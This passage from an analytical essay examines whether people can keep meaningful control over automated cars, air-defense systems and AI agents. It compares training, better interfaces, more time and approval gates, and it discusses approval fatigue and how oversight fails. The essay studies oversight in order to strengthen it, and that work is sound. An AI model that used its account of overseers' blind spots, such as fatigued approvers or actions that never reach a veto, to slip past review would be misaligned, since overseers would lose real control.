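Drivers of partly automated cars face a similar expectation. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, explain the scale that engineers use for automated driving. At levels 1 and 2, the human is still the driver and must supervise constantly. At level 3, the car drives but may prompt the human to take over. At levels 4 and 5, the car never relies on the human to take over. Santoni de Sio and colleagues doubt that ordinary driving lessons and experience prepare people for supervising.

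The main problem is lack of time, as it was for the driver coming home from the pub. Suppose a driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. At 100 kilometers an hour, her car travels 83 meters before it begins to slow down, so she can't prevent a collision with something that appears 60 meters ahead.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes a survey in which people read about a crash and rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were. They also rated whether the driver could have taken control successfully. According to a summary published by PAVE, a campaign for public education about automated vehicles, they mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognized that she was less able to avoid the crash. The survey is evidence about how people judge drivers, not about how well drivers take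 over, but it suggests that a manufacturer could leave a driver with a nearly useless veto and expect the public to hold her responsible when the veto failed.

Air defense crews have worked with automation for much longer. Bode and Watts (2021) examined 28 air defense systems and several well-known failures in *Meaning-less Human Control*. They cite an estimate that 89 states operate such systems, which have a human operator in control but increasingly autonomous features. Bode concludes that decades of developing, testing and using these systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control in specific situations where crews use force. This matters for the debate on newer weapons because states may treat these crews' practices as an acceptable standard.

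Well-known failures can show how control breaks down but not how often, because they leave out the cases in which crews corrected their machines and nobody heard about it. One of the cases, the USS Vincennes's shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, is also a poor example of deference to a machine. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment. On this account, the crew could have held their fire, but the passengers would have been safer if the computer had been able to block the missile.

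### Which remedies restore control?

The usual remedies are training, better interfaces, more time, and machines that wait for approval. Each can change the result of the three-step calculation from the beginning of this section, but they have different effects on what a person can *definitely* prevent:

| Change | Harms prevented | Can she definitely prevent any given act of the machine? |
|---|---|---|
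| None | 55% | no, because one stop in 100 fails |
| The stop always works | 56% | yes, by refusing at once |
| Training or a better screen: she notices 90% of dangerous cases | 62% | no |
| More time: she always decides before the deadline | 79% | no |
| The machine waits for her approval | 80% | yes, by doing nothing |

A perfect stop gives her negative control over every act of the machine, but it prevents fewer than one additional harm in 100. Giving her more time prevents far more harms, though strictly speaking it leaves her with only influence. An engineer who cared only about Rescher's distinction would therefore fix the stop first, even though extending the deadline would do more to protect the people at risk.

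Some evidence suggests that training helps people reject wrong advice from an AI. Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds, then gave them advice from an AI or a human analyst. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who were also about 25 or younger and had attended university. After adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task, they estimated that when the AI gave wrong advice that participants could have checked for themselves, the cadets followed it in 8.3% of cases and the others in 18.2%.

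The academy teaches its cadets about AI and military decisions, which may explain the difference. But it also selects them, and the other group took the test three years earlier, so the comparison can't establish that training was the cause. Their training did not make the cadets better at accepting *correct* advice, which they rejected about as often as the public did. A person who follows wrong advice one time in twelve still has only influence over the mistakes, rather than control.

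Dissanayake and colleagues also found that skill helps. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, their success rate rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often afterward, but they more often recognized a defect when they had evidence of it. Some of this improvement may have come from practice.

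Better interfaces might make errors easier to notice. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction at important points, so that people stop and think, and to help them understand again what an agent is doing. They want employers to rotate overseers, teach them to recognize fatigue, and let them practice the skills they supervise. The experiment with AI suggestions implies that correcting a machine should also take as little effort as possible. So an interface should perhaps make it harder to approve and easier to object, even though people in a hurry would prefer the opposite.

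Better screens can help a person catch an error that the system hasn't detected only if they show her information from which she can work it out. If designers could reliably display every dangerous mistake, they could usually program the machine to stop on the same signal, and wouldn't need her to notice it.

**More time** removes the deadline, which is the biggest obstacle in the calculation. It is not as clear that people trust machines less when they have no deadline. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that the evidence on time pressure and automation bias is mixed, and that the effect may depend on the task. Participants in the coding experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But finding a defect leads to work on fixing it, which may partly explain the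 extra time.

Slowing the system down is not a workable remedy for missile defenses. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, gives the example of a ship's self-defense system. A captain could slow it down only by accepting that some missiles would get through.

**A machine that waits for approval** treats the person's silence as refusal, so she doesn't need to decide quickly or have a working way to stop it. Of the four remedies, only this one gives her negative control over each act by itself, provided the machine can't proceed without her. But the 80% in the table depends on her examining every request as carefully as before.

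AI agents already ask their users for permission, often many times in one task, and Mitchell and colleagues report that users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Suppose this fatigue reduces the share of dangerous requests the user notices from 80% to 50%. She then approves the other half, and the machine causes more harm than it did when she had only an unreliable veto and a deadline. She could still have prevented each of these harms by refusing approval.

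Developers can reduce the fatigue by having the system ask for approval only when an action is dangerous or irreversible. The person then has fewer requests to read and may read them properly. But someone or some software must decide which actions require approval, and she can't veto actions she isn't asked about.
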